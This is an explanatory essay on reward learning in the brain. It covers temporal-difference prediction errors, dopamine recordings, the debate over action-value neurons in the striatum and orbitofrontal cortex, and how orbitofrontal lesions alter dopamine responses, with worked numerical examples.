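# Learned values in the striatum and prefrontal cortex, and what a fixed reward signal guarantees about them

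## Reward, learned value, and the claim that only reward is protected

Reward learning is the process by which an animal learns from experience to seek some things and avoid others. One common account in neuroscience involves two sets of brain circuits. Innate circuits, which function from birth or soon after, respond to sugar, warmth, pain and other outcomes that affected the survival of the animal's ancestors. Learned circuits come to predict which places, objects and actions lead to those outcomes. A young rat treats sugar as good without training, but it has to learn that a certain lever delivers sugar.

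Experience does little to change the innate circuits, so sugar still tastes sweet and fire still burns, whatever an animal comes to want. A cautious view holds that a fixed reward signal protects only the signal itself, not the predictions the animal learns from it. Those predictions guide behaviour and can be wrong even when the signal is fixed, so the animal's mistakes may not correct themselves.

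### Where the circuits are

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord, handles the early processing of taste and pain, and runs reflexes such as swallowing. Together, these regions produce most of the brain's immediate response to good and bad outcomes. For example, according to the review *The influence of the subcortex and brain stem on overeating*, the lateral (outer) hypothalamus receives signals from the brainstem, responds to hormones such as leptin and ghrelin that vary with feeding and fat stores, and sends fibres to the brain's dopamine system. This wiring lets the brain respond more strongly to the same mouthful of food when the animal is hungry than when it is full.

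Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Almost all of these neurons have their cell bodies in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain (the top of the brainstem), the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, as the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes explains in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes a global reward signal that their long fibres carry to the striatum and the frontal cortex.

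The striatum, which lies beneath the cortex (the brain's outer layer), helps to select actions. The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe, links cues to important outcomes. Hoang and Sharpe (2021) argue in *The basolateral amygdala and lateral hypothalamus bias learning towards motivationally significant events* that its basolateral part works with the lateral hypothalamus to favour learning about whatever bears on the animal's current goals. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, maintains goals and plans. The orbitofrontal cortex, on its underside just above the eye sockets, helps an animal work out what its present situation is likely to bring. Researchers disagree about whether any of these regions stores values as such, but all of them change with experience.

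The important distinction in reward learning is between innate reward circuits and learned estimates. The familiar contrast between a clever cortex and a primitive brain beneath it doesn't capture this distinction, because much of the learning happens below the cortex, where the striatum and most of the amygdala lie.

### Reward and value

A *reward signal* is the brain's immediate response to an outcome such as food or pain. A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of how much reward a situation, object or action will lead to. When a child eats a chocolate, the taste triggers the reward signal. The child learns that the wrapper predicts this taste, so the wrapper gains a high value estimate and the child reaches for it.

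Reward and learned value can differ in either direction. If someone fills the wrapper with soap, the child will still reach for it, because the value estimate is high and tasting the soap has not yet lowered it. The child will leave an unlabelled tin of something delicious on the shelf, because the child has no value estimate for it. The taste buds and the circuits behind them are working normally in both cases.

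Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) point out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that the reward value of a stimulus depends partly on the animal's internal state. Water, for example, is much more rewarding to a thirsty animal than to one that has just drunk. On the account at issue, "fixed" therefore describes the rule that connects water, thirst and reward, while the rule's output varies from hour to hour.

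### The temporal-difference error

Value estimates are hard to learn because they concern the future. If the value of the present moment is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, then to check an estimate directly, an animal would have to wait for every reward to arrive and remember which earlier estimates needed changing. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s, avoids this by correcting each estimate using the reward just received plus the next value estimate, which stands in for the rest of the future.

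The method needs two formulas. The first gives the size of the mistake:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the value estimate for the learner's present state, where a state is the situation the learner takes itself to be in. V(next) is the estimate for the state that follows. The reward received on the way is r. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81. The result, δ (delta), is the *prediction error*. It is positive when things turn out better than the learner predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The second formula uses the error to revise the estimate:

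V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The arrow means "replace the old number with the new one". The learning rate is α (alpha), also between 0 and 1. A learner with α = 1 would discard its old estimate at every update, and one with α near 0 would barely change it.

Suppose a light is followed by a drop of juice worth 1. Nothing follows the juice, so V(next) is 0 and γ drops out. The learner initially expects no reward, and α is 0.5. The juice arrives on the first two trials but not on the third.

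| Trial | V(light) before | Reward r | Error δ | V(light) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, juice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, juice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3, no juice | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The same drop of juice produces an error of 1 on the first trial and only 0.5 on the second, because by then the learner half expects it. On the third trial no juice arrives, and the error is −0.75. A learner that expected no juice would have had an error of zero and learned nothing from its absence.

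There is also an error when the light comes on. Before then, the learner's estimate is about 0. At the start of the third trial, the light moves the learner into a state worth 0.75, so the error is 0 + γ(0.75) − 0, or 0.75 if γ is 1. This error is positive even though no juice has arrived. With a longer gap between light and juice, the positive error moves gradually back towards the light. Starkweather and Uchida (2021) trace this process trial by trial. The first unexpected reward raises the estimate for the moment at which it arrived. On the next trial, that higher estimate produces a positive error one step earlier, and so on back towards the cue.

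Schultz and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, repeated updates bring the estimates to their true values. The standard proofs assume that the learner can tell its states apart, that it keeps returning to all of them, and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. This is the best argument for trusting a fixed reward signal, because it shows that such a signal can correct a whole set of learned estimates. But the argument applies only when these conditions hold, and an animal that avoids a place it fears is not returning to all of its states.

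### The dopamine recordings

The equations came from computer science and the psychology of conditioning. Wolfram Schultz and collaborators recorded from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys, and in 1997 Schultz and colleagues used those recordings to connect the equations to the brain.

In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever for fruit juice after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, the monkey was reaching for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons now fired at the light and did not respond to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its resting rate at the time the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light, although nothing in the room marked that moment.

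Dopamine neurons stopped responding to juice that had not changed, so they cannot simply be signaling reward. The monkey's prediction had changed, and the three results match the three kinds of error in the table: a burst for a surprise, little or no response to what the monkey expected, and a dip for a disappointment. When Schultz and colleagues ran the equations on a simulated task, with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60, the model's error moved from the reward to the earlier cue over repeated trials. Omitting the reward on one trial produced a sharp dip at step 60. Older theories of conditioning explain these results less well. The best known, the Rescorla-Wagner model, also learns from errors. But Starkweather and Uchida observe that it does not represent time within a trial, so it would not necessarily predict the response to the cue or a dip at the time the reward was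 due.

The neurons were fairly uniform. Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of them, and they responded similarly to a morsel of apple and to juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not trigger the bursts. Experiments in rats and mice have since supported the link between dopamine and the temporal-difference error, but the uniformity has held up less well. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024) collects evidence that dopamine neurons differ in their genes, connections and firing, and that some carry information about movement and decisions as well as reward. So it is safer to say that many dopamine neurons appear to signal prediction error than to equate dopamine with prediction error.

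The dopamine neurons are in the brainstem, among the innate circuits, but their output depends on what the animal has learned, since two of the three terms in δ are value estimates. Watabe-Uchida, Eshel and Uchida (2017), in *Neural circuitry of reward prediction error*, conclude that the neurons calculate the error themselves from several overlapping inputs rather than simply receiving it from another region. Many models assume that the striatum supplies the learned expectation that cancels a predicted reward. Consistent with this, *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass* reports heavy input from the lower part of the striatum to most of the dopamine populations it examined, though not to the neurons that project to the posterior striatum. So even if r is completely fixed, the teaching signal depends partly on earlier learning.

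### Learning what to do

An animal that can predict reward still has to use the prediction to choose its actions. Schultz and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. It takes a wrong turn, walks on for some time, and runs into a dead end. The rat can't tell from the dead end alone which of its many steps was the mistake.

The *actor-critic* method addresses this problem with two components. The critic learns to estimate the value of each position in the maze, and the actor learns a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state. Both learn from the same prediction error. If a step leads somewhere better than the critic's estimate, the error is positive and the actor becomes more likely to take that step again from that position. A negative error makes the actor less likely to repeat it. The rat can therefore learn that a turn was bad before it reaches the end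 of the maze, because the estimated value drops at the turn.

The actor is plausibly located in the upper part of the striatum, where dopamine fibres and inputs from the cortex meet on the same cells. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) describes one mechanism. An unexpected reward releases dopamine, which acts on a particular receptor and strengthens the connections that were active just beforehand. Whatever the animal was sensing and doing at that moment is then more likely to trigger the same action again.

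The division of labour is efficient, but it lets the critic's mistakes reach the actor. Suppose the rat stands at a junction with an estimated value of 0.5 and turns left into a corridor that it values at 0.9. There is no food at the junction, so with γ = 1 the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the rat's tendency to turn left gets stronger. If someone emptied the food bowl at the end of the corridor an hour ago, the error at the junction is still 0.4. A negative error arises only when the rat reaches the bowl and finds it empty, and that error first lowers the estimate for the last stretch of corridor. The correction may take several more trips to reach the junction, even though the reward circuits have worked perfectly throughout.

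Schultz and colleagues raised a related worry about their own model. The error is a single number, which carries no information about what kind of reward was involved or which stimulus produced it. An animal that learned from this error alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They inferred that other brain structures must keep track of these details.

### Innate steering and learning from scratch

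Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, extends this division between reward and learned value to the whole brain. He distinguishes a Learning Subsystem, which starts life with no useful content and acquires it through experience, from a Steering Subsystem, which does not. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The Steering Subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, and one of its jobs is to send the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

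Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have attached that reaction to cells in the visual cortex, because the visual cortex learns its categories from scratch and nothing in the genome specifies which cells will end up representing dark shapes. The reaction therefore needs a separate detector, which is in the brainstem. The same reasoning limits what reward can directly depend on. Innate circuits have no direct access to learned concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce. They can respond to the taste of a meal, but not to the belief that led a person to the restaurant.

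Adam Marblestone, who had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training signals, endorses the two-part picture in the magazine Asterisk but says it is far from validated in its details. Cell biology offers some support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons by the genes they express. The hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring deep structures have the greatest variety of cell types, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat a modest set of types many times. We would expect this pattern if evolution had built special-purpose machinery in the first group of regions and general-purpose learning machinery in the second. The evidence is indirect, however, because a large variety of cells does not show that those cells are closed to learning.

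This account differs from the discredited "triune brain" theory of a reptilian core with newer layers on top, because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both subsystems. The innate drives are not all base, either. Byrnes maintains in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that every human desire, including those for compassion and justice, comes directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. Even if that is right, a desire that came from reward can stop matching the reward that acting on it would bring. The rat's fondness for the left turn, for example, came from a bowl that is now empty.

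### The claim and the dispute over how fixed the circuits are

The claim can now be put in three steps.

1. Learning does little to rewrite the circuits that produce the reward signal.
2. Behaviour follows value estimates, habits and goals that the animal has learned.
3. So protecting the reward signal does not by itself put the learned part right.

A choice has to be made before its outcome, and the reward signal arrives only afterwards. In the equations, r affects behaviour only by updating value estimates, and each update changes only the estimates for states the learner has been through and for whatever else the brain treats as similar.

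A fixed reward signal still leaves room for several problems. In *value drift*, learned values change when no reward has changed. In *misgeneralisation*, an animal extends a learned value to a new case where it does not match the reward that would follow. In *gaming the signal*, something produces reward or prediction errors without the benefit that the signal normally tracks. Gaming differs from the other two because the value estimates may predict the signal very well and still lead the animal to make very poor choices.

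Researchers disagree about whether learning changes the innate circuits so little. Defenders of the two-part picture accept that it changes them somewhat. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins, and another in the rat that increases appetite for salt after repeated salt loss. Byrnes compares these to single adjustable settings in a program and contrasts them with the millions of connections that change in the cortex. Chen and Macosko take a similar view of how puberty, body fat and social dominance shift the balance among drives.

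The lateral hypothalamus is a harder case. Sharpe (2023) objects to the usual view of it as a switch for feeding, since it is also critical for learning about cues that predict food. Its role can also change with experience. Sharpe, Batchelor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) optogenetically silenced a class of neurons there while rats learned that a tone came before a foot shock. This made no difference in rats with no previous training. Other rats first learned that a tone predicted a sugar pellet, then that a light predicted shock. Silencing the same neurons during the shock training slowed their learning, and they still showed less fear in a later test with the neurons working normally. In another experiment, some rats first saw a light paired with food and others saw the light alone. Only the first group came to depend on the neurons for learning fear. The groups were small, four to seven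 rats each, but the effect appeared in two separate experiments.

Learned cues also affect the circuits for hunger. The review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* (2025) describes neurons elsewhere in the hypothalamus that drive an underfed animal to look for food. A cue the animal has learned to associate with food reduces these neurons' activity before the animal eats. The cue acts through lateral hypothalamic cells, which respond more strongly when it predicts more calories.

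These findings are evidence that experience can affect the hypothalamus, but they do not show that experience made sugar unpleasant or shock pleasant. In Sharpe's rats, experience changed which neurons took part in learning about shock, which is compatible with a stable rule about which outcomes are good and bad. If later work found that learning changes the rule itself, the reward signal would need protecting too, and the learned estimates would be no safer than before.

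An opposite challenge, from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, could weaken the claim more. They hold that the cortex has innate content of its own. To the extent that they are right, some values that seem learned may have innate limits on how far they can change, and the reward signal would not be the only thing limiting them.

The argument alone does not establish how far learned values go wrong in practice, or how easily reward corrects them, because both depend on the case. For a rat short of salt, a person with a gambling habit, or an artificial agent with a hand-written reward function, we need to establish which errors the fixed signal corrected, which it left in place, and what had to happen before a correction could occur. In the monkey's case, one missed drop of juice cut the estimate for the light from 0.75 to 0.375, which is still 0.375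 too high if the juice has stopped for good. The correction required the monkey to see the light, expect juice and not receive it.

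## Whether neurons in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex store values

The value of 0.375 that the light keeps in the juice example is a number in a model, and the argument about learned values applies to real animals only if something in the brain represents such values. Many neuroscientists think that neurons in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex do, because their firing rises and falls with the reward an animal can expect. Critics reply that slow drift in firing can produce the same correlation by chance, and that an animal could learn to choose well without estimating reward.

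### Action values in the striatum

An *action value* is an estimate of the reward that a particular action, such as turning left, will bring. Samejima and colleagues (2005), in *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum*, looked for action values in two macaque monkeys. Each monkey held a handle in the centre for one second and then turned it left or right. A green light meant that 0.2 ml of water would follow, and a red light meant 0.07 ml. Each turn had its own chance of earning the larger drink, which stayed the same for a block of 30 to 150 trials and then changed. In a "90-50" block, for example, the chance was 90 per cent for a left turn and 50 per cent for a right turn.

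These blocks separate the value of a turn from the monkey's choice of turn. A monkey should prefer left in both the 90-50 and the 50-10 blocks, although a left turn is worth less in the second. Its preference should switch from left in the 90-50 block to right in the 10-50 block, although a right turn is worth the same in both. A neuron that tracks the value of a right turn should therefore fire equally in those two blocks.

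The team recorded 504 neurons and analysed the 142 that responded to some event in the task and fired more than once a second during the hold. In 55 of them (39 per cent), firing before the turn correlated with the value of one turn and not the other. Twelve of the 55 also varied with the monkey's choice or the speed of its response, which leaves 43, or 30 per cent of the 142. Only 16 tracked the difference between the two values. Other groups found similar shares in later experiments, and the idea of action values in the striatum became widely accepted.

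### Neurons that drift

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that the evidence for neurons in the striatum that encode action values was much weaker than it looked. Suppose left turns are rewarded 10 per cent of the time for 40 trials and 90 per cent of the time for the next 40. A neuron unrelated to reward gradually fires faster during the session, perhaps because the animal is getting tired, so its firing is higher in the second block. A standard test will treat the 80 trials as 80 independent pieces of evidence that the neuron tracks the value of turning left, even though there was only one change in reward and one slow drift. A neuron whose firing drifted downward would also pass the test, as one that fires less when the value is high.

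If a neuron's firing rate drifts at random, recording more trials makes a false positive more likely, because a weaker correlation is enough to pass the test as the number of trials grows.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rate took a small random step on every trial, with no connection to any task. The standard analysis classified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons, the same share as among simulated neurons that did track an action value. They then matched real recordings to simulated rewards that the animals had never received. The analysis found apparent action values in 36 per cent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

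Their proposed control compares each neuron's firing with the action values from many different sessions. If a neuron recorded on Tuesday tracks that session's rewards, its firing should match Tuesday's action values better than Wednesday's, whereas a neuron whose firing simply drifts will match both about equally well. They tried this on simulated neurons and on another group's recordings of 214 neurons from the lower striatum and neighbouring ventral pallidum of rats.

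| Neurons | Standard test | Compared with other sessions | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, tracking an action value | 42% | 29% | about 10% |
| Simulated, drifting at random | 42% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Recorded in rats (stricter threshold) | 32% | 3.6% | about 2% |

The control misses some real action-value neurons, but in the simulation it found about two-thirds as many as the standard test. In the rats it found about a ninth as many, so the control's lower sensitivity is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The result covers only one set of recordings. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not apply the control to the upper striatum, where other groups had reported more action-value neurons, because the raw data were not public. They concluded that action values in the striatum remained unproven, which is weaker than claiming there are none.

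The main reply came from a group that had reported many of these neurons. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed recordings from 27 rats that chose between two arms of a maze for water. One of their tests scrambles the timing of a neuron's slow fluctuations while preserving their strength. A neuron counts as encoding action values only if its real firing matches those values better than nearly all of 1,000 scrambled versions do. For simulated neurons with no link to value, the expected false-positive rate was 5 per cent. The ordinary test gave more than 10 per cent, and the scrambling test gave about 5 per cent.

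With most of the stricter tests, Shin and colleagues still found action-value signals in every area they examined except the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum. The comparison across sessions identified fewer neurons with these signals, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. They think this comparison is too strict for their data because every session had a similar sequence of blocks, so action values were similar across sessions.

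Drift seems to have inflated the early counts without accounting for all of them. It is less clear whether the surviving signals are evidence of storage. Shin and colleagues also found them in the hippocampus, which is better known for memory and navigation, and if value signals are nearly everywhere, finding one in a region is weak evidence that the brain stores its estimates there. An estimate also has to last from one trial to the next, probably in the strength of connections between neurons, and these experiments recorded only firing.

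### Learning to act without estimating reward

A deeper objection is that an animal may not need action values in the first place. It could learn a policy directly, strengthening actions that reward follows and weakening the others. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such a learner using a standard algorithm called REINFORCE. Everything it learns is in one number, W, which sets the probability of choosing left:

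P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

After each choice, the learner adjusts W:

W ← W + α(2R − 1)(a − P(left))

R is 1 if the choice brought a reward and 0 if it did not, and a is 1 for left and 0 for right. With W at 0, the learner chooses left half the time. If it chooses left and gets a reward, W rises to 0.085 at the study's learning rate of α = 0.17, and the probability of choosing left rises to about 52 per cent. Without the reward, that probability falls to about 48 per cent. This learner took 228 trials on average to master four blocks of changing rewards, compared with 174 for one that estimated action values.

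W does not predict reward. If left and right both bring a lot of reward, or both bring little, the rule does not change W on average. W may therefore encode which way the learner tends to turn without encoding how much reward is available.

Analyses of recordings can easily mistake a neuron that tracks a policy for one that tracks a value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing followed the probability of going left, and the standard analysis classified 38 per cent of them as action-value neurons. That probability rises with the apparent value of left and falls with that of right, so a policy neuron should correlate with both values. But firing is noisy, and often only one of the two correlations is significant, which makes the neuron look as if it tracks the value of a single action. Excluding neurons that correlated with the choice, much as Samejima and colleagues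 had done, still left 24 per cent misclassified.

One way to tell value neurons from policy neurons is to look at the sum of the two action values. Raising both values equally makes the situation better without changing which action is preferable, so a policy neuron's firing should not vary with the sum. In every rat brain area that Shin and colleagues tested, signals related to the sum were stronger than signals related to the difference, which is hard to reconcile with the view that these areas carry only a policy. But the results don't fit neatly with the view that each action's value has its own neurons either, because in any one area at most 23 per cent of the action-value neurons tracked an action value without also tracking the sum or the difference.

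The sum is close to what the critic in an actor-critic model estimates, namely how good the present state is. A brain could therefore keep a value for the state and a policy for acting in it, with no stored value for each action. One model of this kind, which *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* (2016) describes, starts from the fact that the striatum has two main types of output neuron. One type promotes movement and the other suppresses it. In the model, connections from the cortex to the two types store a tendency to perform an action, G, and a tendency to withhold it, N:

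G ← G + αG(r − V)

N ← N − αN(r − V)

V is the value estimate for the state, and r − V is the prediction error when nothing follows the reward. If the tendencies G and N both start at 1, α is 0.2, and a reward of 1 arrives when V is 0.5, G rises to 1.1 and N falls to 0.9. The striatal connections in this model store tendencies, but training them still requires a value estimate.

Real striatal neurons fit such models imperfectly. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that the activity of the two types is highly correlated, even though they have opposite effects on action. We might have expected one type to become less active as the other became more active.

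Newer experiments also suggest that there may be no single code. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026), monkeys saw an object and decided whether to choose it. While they were deciding, signals in the lower part of the striatum changed from reflecting the object's value to reflecting the choice. The experimenters then electrically stimulated 56 sites in two monkeys. Stimulation made the monkey more likely to take the object at some sites and less likely at others. So activity in this region affects choice, but the stimulation could have altered a value or directly altered a tendency to act, and either would produce the same behaviour.

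### Offers of juice in the orbitofrontal cortex

In the best-known orbitofrontal experiments, a monkey chooses between two juices offered in varying amounts. If it is indifferent between one drop of grape and three drops of apple, a drop of grape is worth about three times as much to it as a drop of apple. The experimenter can then look for neurons whose firing varies with this subjective value.

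*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) describes three groups of neurons found in these recordings. One tracks the value of a particular juice on offer, another tracks which juice the monkey chooses, and a third tracks the value of the chosen juice. The offer signals don't depend on which side the juice appears on, unlike the striatal signals for left and right turns. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports matching groups of neurons, except that their signals depended on where the juice was.

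Some of these signals also depend on what the animal wants at the time. As *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) recounts, orbitofrontal neurons that respond to an odour associated with a juice respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

Whether the neurons encode value itself is less clear. Stalnaker, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors*, recorded from 831 orbitofrontal neurons in rats that worked for drops of chocolate or vanilla milk. Of these, 347 responded to reward. As a group they fired in anticipation of each drop and, unlike dopamine neurons in the same task, did not fire more when the drop was a surprise, as expected of a prediction. But the firing of 144 of the 347 also varied with the flavour, alone or in combination with the side or the number of drops, although rats liked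 the two flavours equally. A neuron that carried only value should not distinguish them. An animal could work out a value from an expectation of "three drops of chocolate on the left", but the expectation is not itself a value. Some researchers therefore see the region as a map of the states in a task.

Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex gives conflicting results. In monkeys, weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison between juices without changing the value of each offer. Kuwabara and colleagues found that silencing the lateral part of the region in mice made choices much more erratic. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found no effect from silencing the medial part. Differences in species and subregion may explain some of this disagreement. It may also arise because choosing and learning are hard to separate when an animal does both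 on every trial.

### Values for learning and values for choosing

Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, studied this question with a task in which rats choose between one pair of ports and learn about the value of another pair. A rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice port lights up the left outcome port on 80 per cent of trials and the right one on 20 per cent, and the other choice port does the reverse. The rat then has to go to the lit outcome port. One outcome port gives water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap without warning.

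The rat has to learn the values of the outcome ports, and it can work out the values of the choice ports from them. If it values the left outcome port at 0.8 and the right one at 0.2, the choice port that leads left 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other choice port is worth 0.32.

The rats behaved as if they made this calculation. They were less likely to repeat a rewarded choice if it had led to the outcome port by the uncommon route, because the other choice port was more likely to lead back there. A rule that only strengthened whichever choice came before the water would make the rats equally likely to repeat the choice after either route. This is some of the better behavioural evidence that rats learn an estimate tied to an outcome, as well as a tendency to act.

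Miller and colleagues recorded 477 units (single neurons or small clusters) in six rats. When a rat entered the outcome port, the firing of 36 per cent of the units varied with the value of that port. At most 7 per cent varied with the difference in value between the choice ports, and 13 per cent with the value of the port the rat chose. Their statistical test preserved the order of trials within each session, which gives some protection against drift in the neurons' firing.

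They then used light to silence the region briefly in nine rats. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port made the next choice less consistent with planning. Silencing it between the end of the reward and the next choice had no detectable effect. To work out what the silencing had disrupted, they used a learning rule that separates the old estimate from the new reward:

V ← aV + bR + (1 − a − b) × 0.5

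Here a is the weight on the old estimate, b is the weight on the latest reward, and 0.5 is what a rat would earn by choosing at random. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and the rat has just received water. The new estimate is 0.9 if the port had a good record, with V at 0.8, and 0.6 if it had a poor record, with V at 0.2. The gap of 0.3 comes entirely from earlier trials. If silencing reduces a to 0.2 but leaves b at 0.5, the two results are 0.81 and 0.69, so the gap shrinks to 0.12 even though the latest reward counts for as much as before.

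The rats showed this pattern. Silencing had no significant effect on the influence of the latest outcome, but it weakened the influence of the two outcomes before that. Miller and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the existing estimate to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. On this account, an error in the region's estimate would affect choices indirectly, by distorting what the rat learns next.

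The "not choice" in Miller and colleagues' title is slightly too strong, because their recordings did contain weak signals about the choice ports. The claim also conflicts with the juice experiments in monkeys and mice. Miller and colleagues suggest that the region may help update an animal's policy whenever new information arrives. In their task that happens after an outcome, but in a juice task it could happen when the offers appear, just before the choice. Their rats worked only for a fixed drop of water, so the recordings could reflect either a general value estimate or an expectation of water in particular.

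### If there are only policies

The evidence favours some kind of learned reward prediction in both regions, though probably not a list of values with one neuron for each action. If the sceptics are right and the brain learns only tendencies to act, the idea of a wrong value estimate would no longer apply, because a tendency can't be false in the way a prediction can. But what the brain learns would still be distinct from the reward signal. In the REINFORCE rule, the reward R comes from outside and the learned weights W determine the choice, so keeping R accurate doesn't guarantee that W suits the present situation.

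Correction could even be slower than in a value learner. Suppose W has risen to about 4.6, so that a rat turns left 99 per cent of the time, and then left turns are no longer rewarded. After the first unrewarded turn, W falls by 0.17 × 0.01, or 0.0017, which barely changes the rat's preference. In the simulations by Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, the value learner had a learning rate of 0.1, so one unrewarded turn would cut an estimate of 0.9 to 0.81.

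Some learned tendencies may not depend on reward at all. To describe their rats' behaviour, Miller and colleagues had to include in their model a tendency to repeat recent choices. The rule that updates this tendency has no term for reward, so a choice has the same effect on it whether or not water follows. The tendency weakens only when the rat chooses the other port.

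## How damage to the orbitofrontal cortex changes the dopamine error signal

A value estimate changes with reward, unlike a tendency to repeat choices. But the prediction error depends partly on existing value estimates, so a mistaken estimate affects the signal that should correct it.

Suppose a rat expects 2 units of juice after a light but receives 1, and no further reward follows. The error is 1 − 2 = −1, even though the juice tastes as good as ever. In an actor-critic learner, this error makes the rat less likely to repeat whatever it did to get the juice, even if no other action would have been better. The error is still useful because it lowers an estimate that was too high.

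An overvalued cue can also pass its value to other cues. Suppose an experimenter starts playing a new tone just before the light. When the light comes on, the rat moves from a state worth 0 to a state worth 2, so with γ = 1 the error is 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, although no juice has arrived. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first four trials go like this:

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | V(tone) after | Error at the juice | V(light) after |
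|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.125 |
| 4 | −0.125 | 1.1875 | −0.125 | 1.0625 |

The estimate for the light falls steadily towards 1. The estimate for the tone rises to 1.25, more than the juice is worth, and starts to fall only on the fourth trial, after the estimate for the light has dropped below it.

### Recording dopamine neurons without orbitofrontal input

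If real dopamine neurons work like this, damage to a region that supplies learned information should change how they respond to an unchanged reward. In 2011, researchers at the University of Maryland and Princeton University tested this by using a toxin to destroy part of the orbitofrontal cortex on one side of the brain in seven rats. Six other rats had a sham operation that left the region intact. The researchers then recorded from the ventral tegmental area on the same side. Because the other hemisphere still worked, both groups learned and chose equally well, so differences in behaviour could not explain differences in firing.

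In each trial, the rat put its nose into a port that released one of three odours. One odour meant that only the left well would give sugar solution, another meant that only the right well would, and the third meant that the rat could choose either well. In the first block of trials, one well gave the solution after half a second and the other after one to seven seconds. In the second block, the researchers swapped the delays without warning. In the third block, one well gave two drops and the other gave one, and in the fourth block the researchers swapped the amounts. After each change, some drops arrived unexpectedly and others failed to arrive.

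The researchers identified likely dopamine neurons by the shape of their electrical signals and focused on those that fired more at reward. There were 30 of these in the sham group and 50 in the lesioned group. In the sham group, the neurons responded to unexpected and missing drops much as those in Schultz's monkeys had. Both responses were largest at the start of a block and faded as the rat learned the new arrangement.

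In the lesioned group, the response to an unexpected drop was weaker at the start of a block and changed little afterwards. None of the 50 neurons significantly reduced its firing when an expected drop did not come. The lesions had destroyed only about a third of the target area, so the effect was large for partial damage.

When the odour specified a well, neurons in both sham and lesioned rats fired more if that well was the better one, though the difference was smaller in lesioned rats. On free-choice trials the odour was always the same, so the coming reward depended only on which well the rat intended to choose. In sham rats, neurons fired more after the odour when the rat was about to go to the better well, but this difference was absent in lesioned rats.

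The researchers also stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex electrically in anaesthetised rats. Of 15 likely dopamine neurons, 11 fired less during the stimulation and two fired more. Orbitofrontal cells that project out of the region usually excite their targets, so the inhibition probably passes through other cells first.

### Lost value or a lost place in the task

The results in lesioned rats did not fit the researchers' initial hypothesis that the orbitofrontal cortex sends the dopamine neurons an estimate of how much reward to expect. They tested this hypothesis by removing the value estimates from a temporal-difference model. Without them the error is simply r, so every drop should produce a burst as large as a healthy rat's response to a complete surprise. The lesioned rats' response was smaller than that. Neurons in the model also could not distinguish a good odour from a bad one, but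 the lesioned rats' neurons still did when the odour specified the well.

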